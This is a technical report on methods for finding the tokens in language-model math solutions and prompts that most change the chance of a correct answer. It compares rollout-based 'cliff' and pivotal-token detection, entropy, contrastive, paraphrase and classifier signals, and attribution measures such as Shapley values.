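The rule in step 3 gives both parts the same amount of surprise rather than the same number of tokens. A token with a probability near 1 has a log-probability near zero and adds little to the total, so the search makes few cuts in predictable text, where V hardly changes. If a 500-token response contains one pivotal token and each cut halves the length, about nine cuts isolate it, using about eleven estimates of V instead of 500.

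The report illustrates pivotal tokens with a solution that GPT-4o wrote to a MATH problem. The model had to find the constant term t of a cubic polynomial, which equals minus the product of its three roots. V was 0.31 at the start and rose from 0.42 to 0.93 when the model wrote that t corresponds to the "negative" of the product. A few tokens later, the model wrote the first factor, "(a", and V fell from 0.95 to 0.71. These estimates come from 529 rollouts per position, so a change of 0.2 is more than six standard errors.

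The token probabilities in this example agree with the identity. "Negative" had a probability of 0.31, so the alternatives led to the right answer about 19% of the time. The most likely alternative was "product", which leaves out the minus sign. "(a" had a probability of 0.12, and its alternatives succeeded about 98% of the time. In both places the model did not write its most probable token. The first choice raised the chance of a correct answer and the second lowered it, although the final answer was correct.

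A pivotal token isn't always a mistake. In another of the report's examples, the model has to clear the fractions from an equation and can begin by either "cross-multiplying" or "multiplying both sides by" the denominators. Both are valid algebra, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies.

The search can miss pivotal tokens. If V falls from 0.7 to 0.3 within a stretch and returns to 0.7 before the end, the estimates at the two ends match, so the search does not examine the tokens between them. According to the report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if V rises or falls almost steadily, and Bachmann and colleagues measured this in a minority of solutions. Pivotal tokens are rare on problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, so the phi-4 developers kept only questions with an initial V between 0.2 and 0.8 when they used the search to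 produce training data.

### Testing every token against the noise

With fewer rollouts, a fixed threshold becomes unreliable. At 64 rollouts and a V of 0.5, a change of 0.2 is only 2.3 standard errors. Ko and colleagues therefore use a threshold that depends on the expected noise. Let a be the estimate of V before a token and b the estimate after it, each from N rollouts. The token is a cliff if

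a − b > 0.1 + 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/N + b(1 − b)/N).

The square root is the standard error of the difference. Multiplied by 1.645, it gives the margin for a one-sided test at the 95% level, and the 0.1 is a minimum size for the drop. In the Qwen3-4B solution mentioned earlier, 44 of 64 rollouts started before the token succeeded, and 22 of 64 started after it did, so a = 0.69 and b = 0.34. The standard error is 0.083 and the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.24. The drop is 22/64 = 0.34, which exceeds the threshold, so the token is a cliff. A drop from 0.50 to 0.30 would meet a fixed threshold of 0.2 but would not count as a cliff here, because the adaptive threshold would also be 0.24.

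With 64 rollouts, the threshold is at least 0.18, so a solution whose V stays below 0.18 cannot contain a cliff. This excludes problems that the model almost never solves. V stayed below 0.18 in 52.5% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest Llama model in the study.

Ko and colleagues tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K, which resembles GSM8K, 100 from MATH500, a subset of MATH, and all 30 from AIME 2025. Each model wrote one solution per problem. Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 contained cliff tokens, with 709 such tokens in total. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B was factorizing 1,092 and wrote 2 × 2 × 7 instead of 2 × 2 × 3. Most continuations after that 7 gave a wrong answer. The 7 is also the error that a human reader would mark, but cliff tokens, like Lin and colleagues' tokens, do not always coincide with such errors.

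### Another attempt from before and after the cliff

If a cliff causes the failure, the model should succeed more often when it resumes just before the token than just after it. Ko and colleagues tested this on the first cliff in each incorrect trace. They drew new continuations instead of reusing the rollouts that had identified the cliff, so failure after the token was not guaranteed by construction, unlike in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Across 21 traces from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of attempts succeeded when resumed before the cliff and 23% when resumed after it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 23 to 50 percentage points.

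Other results were much weaker. For Qwen3-4B on GSM1K the rates were 38% and 36%, based on four traces. For Gemma-3-4B on MATH500 they were 48% and 39%, and the confidence interval included zero.

In 64 attempts starting before the cliff, the model solved every problem at least once. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that the traces are solvable without the cliff token, but the way cliffs are selected makes this result almost inevitable. A token counts as a cliff only if the estimated V before it is at least 0.18, and with a success rate of 18%, the chance that all 64 attempts fail is about three in a million. When the attempts started after the cliff, the average pass@64 was still 0.86, so a cliff usually makes success less likely without ruling it out.

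The selection should also give the cliff definition some advantage in a direct comparison with Lin and colleagues' definition, because it picks positions where V was still substantial and theirs has no such requirement. On the same incorrect traces, resuming before the first cliff led to more correct answers than resuming before their critical token in 18 of 19 combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rates were 43% and 12%. (The 43% is below the 60% above because it counts traces without a cliff as failures.) The comparison still confirms that the critical token often marks the end of a decline that began earlier.

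### Cliffs at tokens that had no alternative

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three groups.

- **Deterministic:** the most probable token at a position with an entropy below 0.0561 nats, which means that its probability was above 0.99.
- **Uncertain:** the most probable token at a position with higher entropy.
- **Sampled-off:** a less probable token at a position with higher entropy.

Sampled-off tokens make up 2.5% to 4.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but 18% to 62% of cliffs. The total-probability bound implies that real cliffs should show this pattern. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced each of the 17 sampled-off cliffs with the most probable token at that position, and V rose in 15 cases.

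Deterministic cliffs, which make up 9% to 48% of the cliffs depending on the model, are harder to accept. The bound limits their true drop to 0.01, but every detected cliff shows a drop of at least 0.18. Under the sampling settings used, the true drop is actually zero. The rollouts used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a limit, here between 0.80 and 0.95. The token at a deterministic cliff has a probability above 0.99, so it is the only one kept, and every rollout that starts just before it must begin with it. The estimates before and after the token therefore measure the same quantity.

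Ko and colleagues vary both the minimum drop and the entropy cut-off but do not estimate how many cliffs noise alone would produce. The estimates below are this report's own and are unpublished.

If V is constant at 0.5, the number of successes out of 64 still has about a 0.3% chance per position of falling by at least 16, which produces a false positive. The rate is about 0.1% if V is 0.2 or 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1. Because the method tests every token, a trace that spends 300 tokens near V = 0.5 will contain about one false cliff on average. The study found 0.44 cliffs per trace.

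The total number of false cliffs can be estimated from the roughly 207 deterministic ones. If none of these is real, their frequency is the rate at which noise exceeds the threshold. Noise should exceed it just as often at other positions, assuming that V is in the middle range equally often there. The share of all cliffs that are false is then the deterministic share of cliffs divided by the deterministic share of all tokens. For Qwen3-8B this is 47.9% / 69.1%, or 69%. Over all seven models, the estimate is about 290 false cliffs out of 709, or four in ten.

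The experiment with new continuations helps separate real cliffs from false ones, because only a real cliff should still show a drop when the researchers measure it again. The last column of the table gives the average difference in success rate at the first cliff of every trace, correct or incorrect, calculated from Ko and colleagues' published results.

| Model | Cliffs | Deterministic | Estimated false | Average drop, measured again |
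|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 48% | 69% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 44% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 45% | 58% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 30% | 46% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 17% | 23% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 9% | 12% | 0.26 |

Every cliff had a drop of at least 0.18 when it was detected, yet on the second measurement the average drop is below 0.18 for four of the seven models. Some shrinkage is normal even for real drops, because selecting the largest measured values favours those that noise inflated. But the drop shrinks most for the models with the most deterministic cliffs, as expected if those cliffs are noise. If false cliffs have no effect, the real ones would have average drops between 0.24 and 0.39, which is plausible.

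A mismatch between how the researchers scored tokens and how they sampled rollouts is a less likely explanation. A difference in temperature would not explain the drop, since the rollouts used temperatures of 1 or lower, which cannot make a near-certain token less likely. A software fault might explain it, for instance if the program split the text before the cliff into different tokens when it restarted the model. But a drop caused by such a fault should recur with new continuations, and for the Qwen3 and Gemma models most of it disappeared.

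Noise could also explain why coarser tests missed so many cliffs. When Ko and colleagues compared V only at the edges of four-token blocks, they detected 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the misses to V recovering within the block. But V would also appear to recover if the estimate at one position was too low by chance and the next one wasn't.

Two of the study's conclusions depend on the deterministic cliffs being real. The first is that larger models fail less from unlucky sampling and more from errors they are certain to make. The deterministic share of detected cliffs grows with model size in both the Qwen3 and Llama families, but it would also grow if larger models had fewer real cliffs, so that noise made up more of those detected. The second is that deterministic cliffs reflect a bias shared across the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-0.6B ranked the same token first at 44 of the 46 deterministic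 cliffs found in Qwen3-8B's traces. But two related models will agree on almost any token that one of them gives a probability above 0.99, such as the second half of a long word.

Raising the minimum drop from 0.1 to 0.2 would remove most of the problem. The count falls from 709 to 202, and noise at V = 0.5 produces a false cliff at fewer than one position in 10,000. Ko and colleagues rejected this setting because it missed many tokens that clearly triggered a failure. Retesting each candidate with new rollouts would keep more of the smaller real drops.

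### Recovery after a wrong turn

Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff, 116 (32.4%) still ended with the right answer. In the Qwen3-4B trace from the worked example, V fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The model also made an arithmetic error that was not at either cliff. It then wrote "But wait" and corrected the calculation, and V rose to 0.80.

A recovery rate of about a third is unsurprising, because a V of 0.34 after a cliff means that 34% of continuations succeed. Recovery was more common in larger models, at 52% of traces for Qwen3-8B against 28% for Qwen3-0.6B. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at correcting themselves. That may be true, but Qwen3-8B also has the highest estimated share of false cliffs, so some of its apparent recoveries may come from traces where V never dropped.

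Bachmann and colleagues looked for sharp drops within correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. Because they examined only correct solutions, the model had recovered from every drop they found. Such drops appeared in 5% of solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40% from Llama-3.1-70B and 41% from Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers call them tangents, approaches that look promising but lead nowhere. They report that tangents are more common in reasoning models, which may find the right answer, discard it and try a flawed alternative. These rates are only weak evidence for that claim, since the reasoning model Qwen3-32B had a rate of 18%, less than half that of Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model.

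These problems can be solved without the drops in V. Bachmann and colleagues also built solutions by repeatedly sampling several candidates for the next piece of text and keeping the one with the highest V. In the examples they show, V rises almost steadily until the solution reaches the correct answer.

Reasoning models can also recover from errors that someone else inserts. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and altered each trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. Three of the seven types of alteration were meant to mislead: a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a solution to an unrelated problem. Two inserted noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other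 two, a paraphrase of the reasoning so far and a step by another model, kept the content correct. The original model then continued each altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations were correct.

By this measure the models recovered almost every time in most settings. Alterations early in the trace did more harm than later ones, and larger models were more robust. However, recovering from noise or misleading text sometimes made the reasoning more than 200% longer.

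The choice of problems partly explains why a model can recover from a whole false step, yet one token of its own can reduce its chances so much. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, where V is usually close to 1, while cliffs occur on problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Their criterion of at least five correct continuations out of eight is also lenient. An alteration that lowered V from 1 to 0.75, a larger drop than many cliffs, would still meet it 89% of the time. Finally, Ko and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with their extended reasoning mode switched off, which left less room to correct mistakes.

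The source of the error probably also matters. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore or override sentences they would not have written themselves, and an invented fact from another model is such a sentence. A wrong token that the model sampled itself was plausible under its own distribution, so the model may be less likely to override it.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" seem to help with recovery. Von Recum and colleagues found that misleading or irrelevant text often triggers them. Their paraphrases removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell even though the content was still correct. Paraphrasing also changes much else about a text's style, so this does not show that the missing doubt caused the drop.

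## Cheaper ways to find critical tokens

Estimating success probability (V) at every token takes a lot of compute, especially for long traces. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours in total, averaging about 0.6 per trace for GSM1K problems, 3 for MATH500 and 7.5 for AIME 2025. At the GSM1K rate, analyzing one trace for each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K would take roughly 4,200 GPU-hours per model. Ko and colleagues call for efficient predictors, which might also let a model back up or try another branch while it is still writing. Several other signals take less compute, but each misses some critical tokens and flags many harmless ones.

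### Token entropy

Recording entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the next-token distribution anyway. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in its extended reasoning mode and collected more than a million tokens. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the model was almost certain of the next token. The top 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats.

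Wang and colleagues also computed the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included many words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that open a derivation, such as "suppose" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. They concluded from this pattern that high-entropy tokens determine the direction of the reasoning and the other tokens continue in that direction.

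To test this, they set separate sampling temperatures for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and for all other positions, varying one while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at high-entropy positions improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense.

Part of this difference would appear even if no high-entropy token mattered. At a position where one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, halving the temperature raises the 0.99 to 0.9999, which changes almost nothing. Doubling it lowers the 0.99 to 0.91, so the model writes the wrong token at about one in eleven such positions, and few solutions would still be correct. The harm from lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions is better evidence that these tokens matter, because it suggests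 that the model does better when it samples from several tokens there. But the experiment changes the temperature at about a fifth of all positions at once, so it doesn't show which of them matter, and changing most of them could be harmless.

### Why an open choice can be harmless

An even choice between two synonyms, such as "thus" and "hence", has high entropy but no effect on the result. In general, if the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the total-probability identity gives the typical size of the change in V (its standard deviation) as

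√(p(1 − p)) × |V₁ − V₂|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the success probabilities after each token. Entropy contains the same information as the first factor and none about the second. For "thus" and "hence" the product is zero, and for the year in the head-of-state example it is √(0.3 × 0.7) × 0.90 = 0.41. Yet a cut-off at 0.672 nats would select the two synonyms and miss the year.

Low entropy is more informative than high entropy, since it guarantees that V will usually change very little. However, at a position with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the improbable token could still ruin the solution. A model that samples without restrictions will pick the improbable token about five times in 500 such positions. You can detect these picks from the token's own probability, but not from the entropy of the position.

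### Entropy compared with rollouts

Ko and colleagues published how cliff tokens and all other tokens are distributed above and below several entropy cut-offs, which allows a direct comparison. The table uses a cut-off of 0.325 nats, the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. It also includes a simpler signal, whether the model wrote a token other than its most probable one.

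| Model | Tokens above 0.325 nats | Share of cliffs there | Tokens that were not the most probable | Share of cliffs there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 44% | 3.2% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 53% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 62% | 3.5% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 72% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18% | 73% | 4.0% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 85% | 3.6% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14% | 42% | 2.7% | 25% |

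Cliffs are therefore two to five times as common at high-entropy positions as in the text overall, and six to seventeen times as common at tokens other than the model's first choice. The true figures are probably higher. If every deterministic cliff is noise, and noise is equally likely at all positions, then about 290 of the 709 cliffs are noise and roughly nine in ten of the real ones are above 0.325 nats.

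Neither signal can identify a cliff without further checks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.55 cliffs per trace. In a 300-token trace, the entropy cut-off would flag about 66 positions containing 0.4 cliffs on average, or one cliff per 165 flagged positions. The rate is higher among tokens that were not the first choice, at about one in 50, but this signal is useless on greedy traces because every token in them is the first choice.

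Both signals could still reduce the number of rollouts. Confirming a drop requires estimating V before and after the token. Doing this only for tokens that were not the first choice would require estimates at 5% to 10% of positions and would cover 39% of the detected cliffs. Comparing V at the edges of 32-token blocks requires estimates at only about 3% of positions and finds 35% of the cliffs, but it locates each cliff only to within a block.

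Other researchers also combine entropy with a second measurement. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) warns that uncertainty does not imply causal importance. Connecting words, for example, can have high entropy but little content. Its method discards tokens with extremely low entropy, then weighs the rest by both entropy and a counterfactual test. Wang and colleagues regard connecting words of this type as forks, and only testing the outcome can show whether a given "however" is one.

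*TIDE* (2026), a method for assigning credit to individual tokens in training, scores each token by multiplying a measure of deviation by a power of the entropy. The researchers checked the score on successful traces against two sets of labels, one from a strong judge model and one from masking or resampling tokens to see whether the outcome flipped. The score identified the labelled tokens better than deviation alone. Altering the 5% of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5%. This is good evidence that the solutions depend on the tokens the score picks out. But the substitutions were forced, so the test does not measure how often the model's own sampling goes wrong at those tokens.

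*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measures a token's influence without generating new text. It replaces the token with a blank, keeps everything else, and calculates the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the token. This takes one extra pass through the text per token, far less compute than rollouts. However, it can miss the tokens that matter most, because the later text stays in place. If a trace says "The current year is 2021" and goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, blanking the year will barely change the final answer, because the model can still copy the Queen's name. A score near zero means the answer doesn't depend directly on the token once the later text is fixed, but the token may have determined all of that text.

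### Contrastive estimation

Lin and colleagues find suspicious tokens by comparing two fine-tuned copies of a model. They sample many solutions to each training problem and check the answers. They train the positive model on one randomly chosen correct solution per problem. They train the negative model on incorrect solutions, one for each of the most common wrong answers, with enough answers included to cover half of all failures. For example, if three of ten failed solutions give answer a, two give answer b and the other five all give different answers, the negative model trains on one solution that ends in a and one that ends in b.

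Both models then assign a probability to each token w of an incorrect solution. With P₊ from the positive model and P₋ from the negative one, the score s is

log s(w) = (1 + β) log P₊(w) − β log P₋(w) − log Z.

The number β sets the strength of the contrast, and Z makes the scores of all possible tokens add up to 1. A low score marks a likely critical token. The following invented example uses β = 1 and borrows a case from Lin and colleagues, in which the model wrote "owed" where "paid" would have been better.

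| Token | P₊ | P₋ | P₊² / P₋ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| gave | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| owed | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Bayes' rule gives a good theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the two models had learned perfectly how often each token comes next in successful and in failing continuations, P₊/P₋ would be the factor by which the token multiplies the odds of success. For "owed" this ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so we could calculate without any rollouts that a V of 0.50 would fall to 0.17.

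In practice the method departs from this ideal. The negative model is trained on few unusual mistakes, because its training data come from the most common wrong answers. The score also contains an extra factor of P₊, which lowers the score of any rare wording. Suppose both models give an odd but harmless synonym a probability of 0.01 and match on every other token. The ratio is 1, so V doesn't change, but the score is 0.01, slightly lower than the unrounded 0.012 for "owed".

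Lin and colleagues report that their method takes as little as 0.002% of the computation of rollout sampling on GSM8K. Their rollouts used about 580,000 tokens per solution, so 0.002% would be about 12 tokens. That figure almost certainly excludes sampling the training solutions and fine-tuning two models, which a researcher would have to repeat for every new model. Lin and colleagues also report that preference training with the method's scores beat other versions of DPO on GSM8K and MATH500. This is only indirect evidence for the scores, because they could improve training even if they didn't identify the same failure-causing tokens as rollouts.

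### Paraphrastic probing

A model sometimes solves a problem in one wording and fails in another. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, use this to search for critical tokens with the original model alone:

1. The model answers the question by greedy decoding, then writes several paraphrases of the question (four for mathematics problems) that preserve the numbers and the logic.
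2. The researchers place the original answer after each paraphrase and have the model compute its next-token distributions along that answer, without generating anything new.
3. Wherever the most probable token differs from the one in the answer, that token becomes a candidate.
4. The candidate's score is the probability of the new favourite minus the probability of the original token. The candidate with the highest score under any paraphrase counts as the critical token.

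One of their problems shows the kind of token they want to find. It asks how many children are among 10,000 spectators at a match if 7,000 are men and the rest are women and children, with five times as many children as women. The model began by writing that it needed to find the number of women, counted all 3,000 remaining spectators as women, and arrived at 15,000 children. When "remaining" replaced "women" there, the model set up an equation for the remaining spectators and got the correct answer, 2,500. If a paraphrase gave "remaining" a probability of 0.55 and "women" 0.20, the score would be 0.35.

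Paraphrases can also change an answer's vocabulary without changing its reasoning. If the new question says "attendees" where the old one said "spectators", the model may strongly prefer "attendees" in its answer too. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, this harmless switch would score 0.85, higher than the real error. If the model instead makes the same mistake under every wording, no token changes and the search finds nothing.

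Shi and colleagues tested the candidates on 100 incorrect GSM8K solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by running rollouts from the candidate tokens and from randomly chosen ones. The success rate was below 5% more often after candidates than after random tokens, and it tended to stay low over the next five to ten tokens. Replacing candidates also raised accuracy more than replacing random tokens. The candidates are therefore better than chance, but a low success rate after a token can mean that the solution had already failed. A stricter test would measure the drop in success rate from just before the token to just after it, or compare the candidates with tokens chosen by entropy instead of at random.

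Their complete system tries ten alternatives at the selected token and chooses the answer that holds up best across paraphrases. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.4% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 31.0% to 50.0% on MATH500. With a random token instead, it reached 82.1% and 42.1%. So about two fifths of the gain on GSM8K and more than half on MATH500 came from the additional attempts rather than from finding a critical token. Those attempts also account for most of the computing time, which was six to eight times that of a single answer on GSM8K.

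### Classifiers trained on rollouts

Another option is to run rollouts once and train a small network to predict their results. *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) does this to speed up speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all at once. To reproduce the target model's distribution exactly, the standard check rejects many tokens that would have done no harm. In the paper's example, a draft solution differs from the target model's preferences in many places, but the only harmful token is a wrong digit in 127 × 72, which the draft gives as 9244 instead of 9144.

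They collected 32,619 draft tokens that the standard check would have rejected on GSM8K problems, with Qwen3-8B as the target and Qwen3-0.6B as the draft. For each token, they estimated the target's probability of success with and without it, and labelled the token a pivot if including it lowered that probability to less than 80% of its value without the token. They then used a second language model to check one successful continuation of each remaining token, and relabelled the token a pivot if the model classified the reasoning as unsound. After both steps, 11% of the tokens were pivots.

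The classifier is a probe, which means that it reads the target model's hidden state (the internal numbers from which the model computes the next token). It also takes the entropy and the probability of the draft token as inputs. On held-out tokens it had an AUC of 0.865, which is the chance that a random pivot scores higher than a random non-pivot. This is useful, but most tokens are not pivots, so many of the flagged tokens could be false positives. For example, a threshold that catches 80% of pivots and wrongly flags 24% of other tokens would be consistent with this AUC, but only three in ten flagged tokens would be pivots. The AUC is for all three inputs together, so it does not show how much the hidden state adds to the entropy and the draft token's probability.

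The labels also differ from a pure rollout measurement. The judge is instructed to count self-correction and unnecessary steps as flaws, so a token can be labeled a "pivot" even if the model always recovers and gets the right answer. Because the draft model proposed the tokens, they are forced substitutions for the target model. A classifier trained on them may not work as well on tokens the target model samples itself.

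Ziashahabi and colleagues then accepted every draft token that scored below a chosen limit. Raising the limit increases both the number of accepted tokens and the speedup over the target model alone.

| Setting | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MBPP (Python programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard check | 94%, 1.57× | 73%, 1.69× | 70%, 1.46× |
| Limit 0.3 | 93.7%, 1.95× | 69.6%, 1.95× | 68.3%, 1.71× |
| Limit 0.5 | 93.4%, 2.33× | 61.6%, 2.33× | 68.6%, 2.00× |
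| Limit 0.7 | 93%, 2.46× | 57%, 2.51× | 64.7%, 2.25× |

The extra speed caused almost no loss of accuracy on GSM8K, the source of the training data. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points at the highest limit. The classifier had never seen such problems, and the test used extended reasoning, which was absent from the answers it had trained on. Small losses can also add up: a token that lowers V by just under 20% does not count as a pivot, but three such tokens could lower V from 0.94 to about 0.48.

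### Smaller samples and a comparison

Sharing samples between neighbouring positions can reduce the number of rollouts needed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues found that their smoothing method helps more when every token is measured. With smoothing, five samples per alternative token were then as accurate as about 22 times as many raw samples, compared with five times as many when only every fourth token was measured. Combining smoothing with wider spacing cut the total number of samples to an eighth, with a small increase in error. The advantage disappears near large forks, so smoothing is better suited to tracing the overall curve than to confirming a single critical token.

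The results in the last column of the table come from different models, problems and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. "None found" means no direct comparison with regenerated text turned up, although one may exist.

| Method | Additional cost | Access needed | Check against rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Almost none | Next-token probabilities | The 14–25% of tokens above 0.325 nats contain 42–85% of cliffs |
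| Token was not the most probable | Almost none | Next-token probabilities | 2.5–4.8% of tokens contain 18–62% of cliffs |
| Blanking one token | One pass through the text per token | Answer probabilities for an edited text | None found |
| Contrastive estimation | Sampled solutions and two fine-tuned models, then one pass through each | Weights and checkable answers | None found; indirect support from training results |
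| Paraphrastic probing | A few paraphrases and one pass for each | Next-token probabilities for a given text | Better than random tokens on 100 incorrect solutions |
| Pivot classifier | Rollouts for about 33,000 tokens once, then very little | Hidden states and checkable answers | AUC of 0.865, on labels that a judge model had partly changed |
| Smoothed rollouts | Up to about 22 times fewer samples | Generated text and next-token probabilities | Close to a 200-sample reference, with no advantage at the largest forks |

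## Influential tokens in the prompt

Researchers measure a prompt token's influence by removing it, changing it or tracing its effect through the network, rather than by resampling it. These methods can give the same token very different scores.

### Four ways to measure influence

Take the question "What currency do shops in Kyoto, Japan accept?" and the probability that a model answers "yen".

The simplest way to measure a word's influence is to delete it, run the model again and record how much the probability of the original answer changes. However, deleting the word can break the sentence, which may itself affect the answer. Replacing the word keeps the sentence intact but adds the new word's meaning. For example, a replacement that produces "Toronto, Japan" also tests how the model handles a contradiction.

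Another method is to block attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which combine information from different positions. At every position, a head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, from that position and all earlier ones. A researcher can set the weight on "Japan" to zero at the positions where the model produces its answer. The word may still affect the answer indirectly, because other positions, such as "accept", may already contain information from it. Deleting the word removes this indirect effect too.

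Gradients measure how much the answer's probability would change if the vector representing a token changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives a score for every token, which takes much less compute than deleting each token in turn. But the scores describe only the effects of small changes to the vectors in the actual prompt.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the words in the set S. For a prompt of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

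φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum running over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the average change when word i joins the prompt, over all orders in which the words could be added. The values of all words add up to the total effect of the prompt. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of words, which is more than a million subsets for 20 words, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

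Suppose the model always answers "yen" if the question contains "Kyoto" or "Japan", and never does otherwise. If the question contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of zero, even though deleting both would lose the answer. Shapley values instead average the effect of adding each word over all possible orders. Whichever of the two words is added first raises the probability of "yen" from 0 to 1, and the other adds 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½.

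Now suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra" only if both "capital" and "Australia" are present. Deleting either word loses the answer, so each has an effect of 1. These effects sum to 2, although deleting both words together has an effect of only 1. The Shapley values are again ½ each, because this time the word added second contributes 1, and each word comes second in half of the possible orders.

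| Measure | Either word is enough | The model needs both words |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from the full question | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Add one word to a question with neither | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient at the full question | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

To compute the gradients, we can let x and y represent the two words, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The probability is then x + y − xy if either word is enough, and xy if both are needed. The gradients with respect to x are 1 − y and y, which are 0 and 1 when both words are present. Shapley values find the redundant words that deletion and gradients miss. But they don't distinguish a prompt that can safely lose a word from one that can't, so it helps to report the effects of deleting and adding words as well.

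### Performance-critical tokens in worked examples

*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied deletion and attention blocking to in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from solved examples in the prompt. Each prompt had an instruction, four examples and a test case. In a news task, each example was "Article:", the text of the article, a newline, "Answer:" and a label such as "Business".

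They divided the tokens of the examples into template words ("Article:", "Answer:"), stopwords (such as "the", "of" and punctuation) and content words (the rest of the text). A group counts as performance-critical if accuracy rises noticeably when the test case can attend only to that group (addition) and falls noticeably when it can attend to everything except that group (deletion). This definition combines the first two rows of the table above. On its own, "Kyoto" would fail the deletion test and "Australia" would fail the addition test, but each pair of words would pass both.

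The main experiment let the model process the whole prompt and then restricted what the test case could attend to. The test case could always attend to the instruction and, when the prompt included examples, to their labels. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six classification datasets.

| What the test case could attend to | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 33B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
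| No examples | 19.5 | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| Labels and content words | 34.3 | 47.9 | 49.5 |
| Labels and stopwords | 53.2 | 72.3 | 77.9 |
| Labels and template words | 56.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Everything | 58.0 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Everything except content words | 57.1 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| Everything except stopwords | 48.1 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| Everything except template words | 34.3 | 48.9 | 57.3 |

The model could therefore do without direct access to the content words, the part a human reader would study. The number of tokens of each type does not explain this, since with the Llama tokenizer the examples contained on average 221 content tokens, 45 stopwords and 53 template tokens. When Bai and colleagues let Mistral 7B attend to only ten randomly chosen tokens of one type, it reached 76.3% with template tokens, 70.8% with stopwords and 58.0% with content words.

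The last row of the table probably overstates the importance of the template. For OpenLlama 3B, its scores match those for labels and content words on all six datasets, to the decimal. This would be very unlikely if the stopwords were visible in one run and hidden in the other, especially since stopwords without content gave 53.2%. The appendix reports another run in which the newlines stayed visible according to the text, but not according to the caption. In that run, hiding the template words lowered accuracy by 2 to 18 points, depending on the model, instead of 23 to 38, and hiding the stopwords lowered it by at most 1 point. By the two-part definition, the evidence for template words is good in most models, while stopwords look more like "Kyoto", useful alone but redundant when the template is visible.

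### How content reaches the template positions

Although the text "Answer:" doesn't describe the article before it, the model's internal state at "Answer:" can contain information about the article, because attention at that position can draw on the article's words. When the model processes the test case, it can then get this information by attending to "Answer:" without attending to the article itself.

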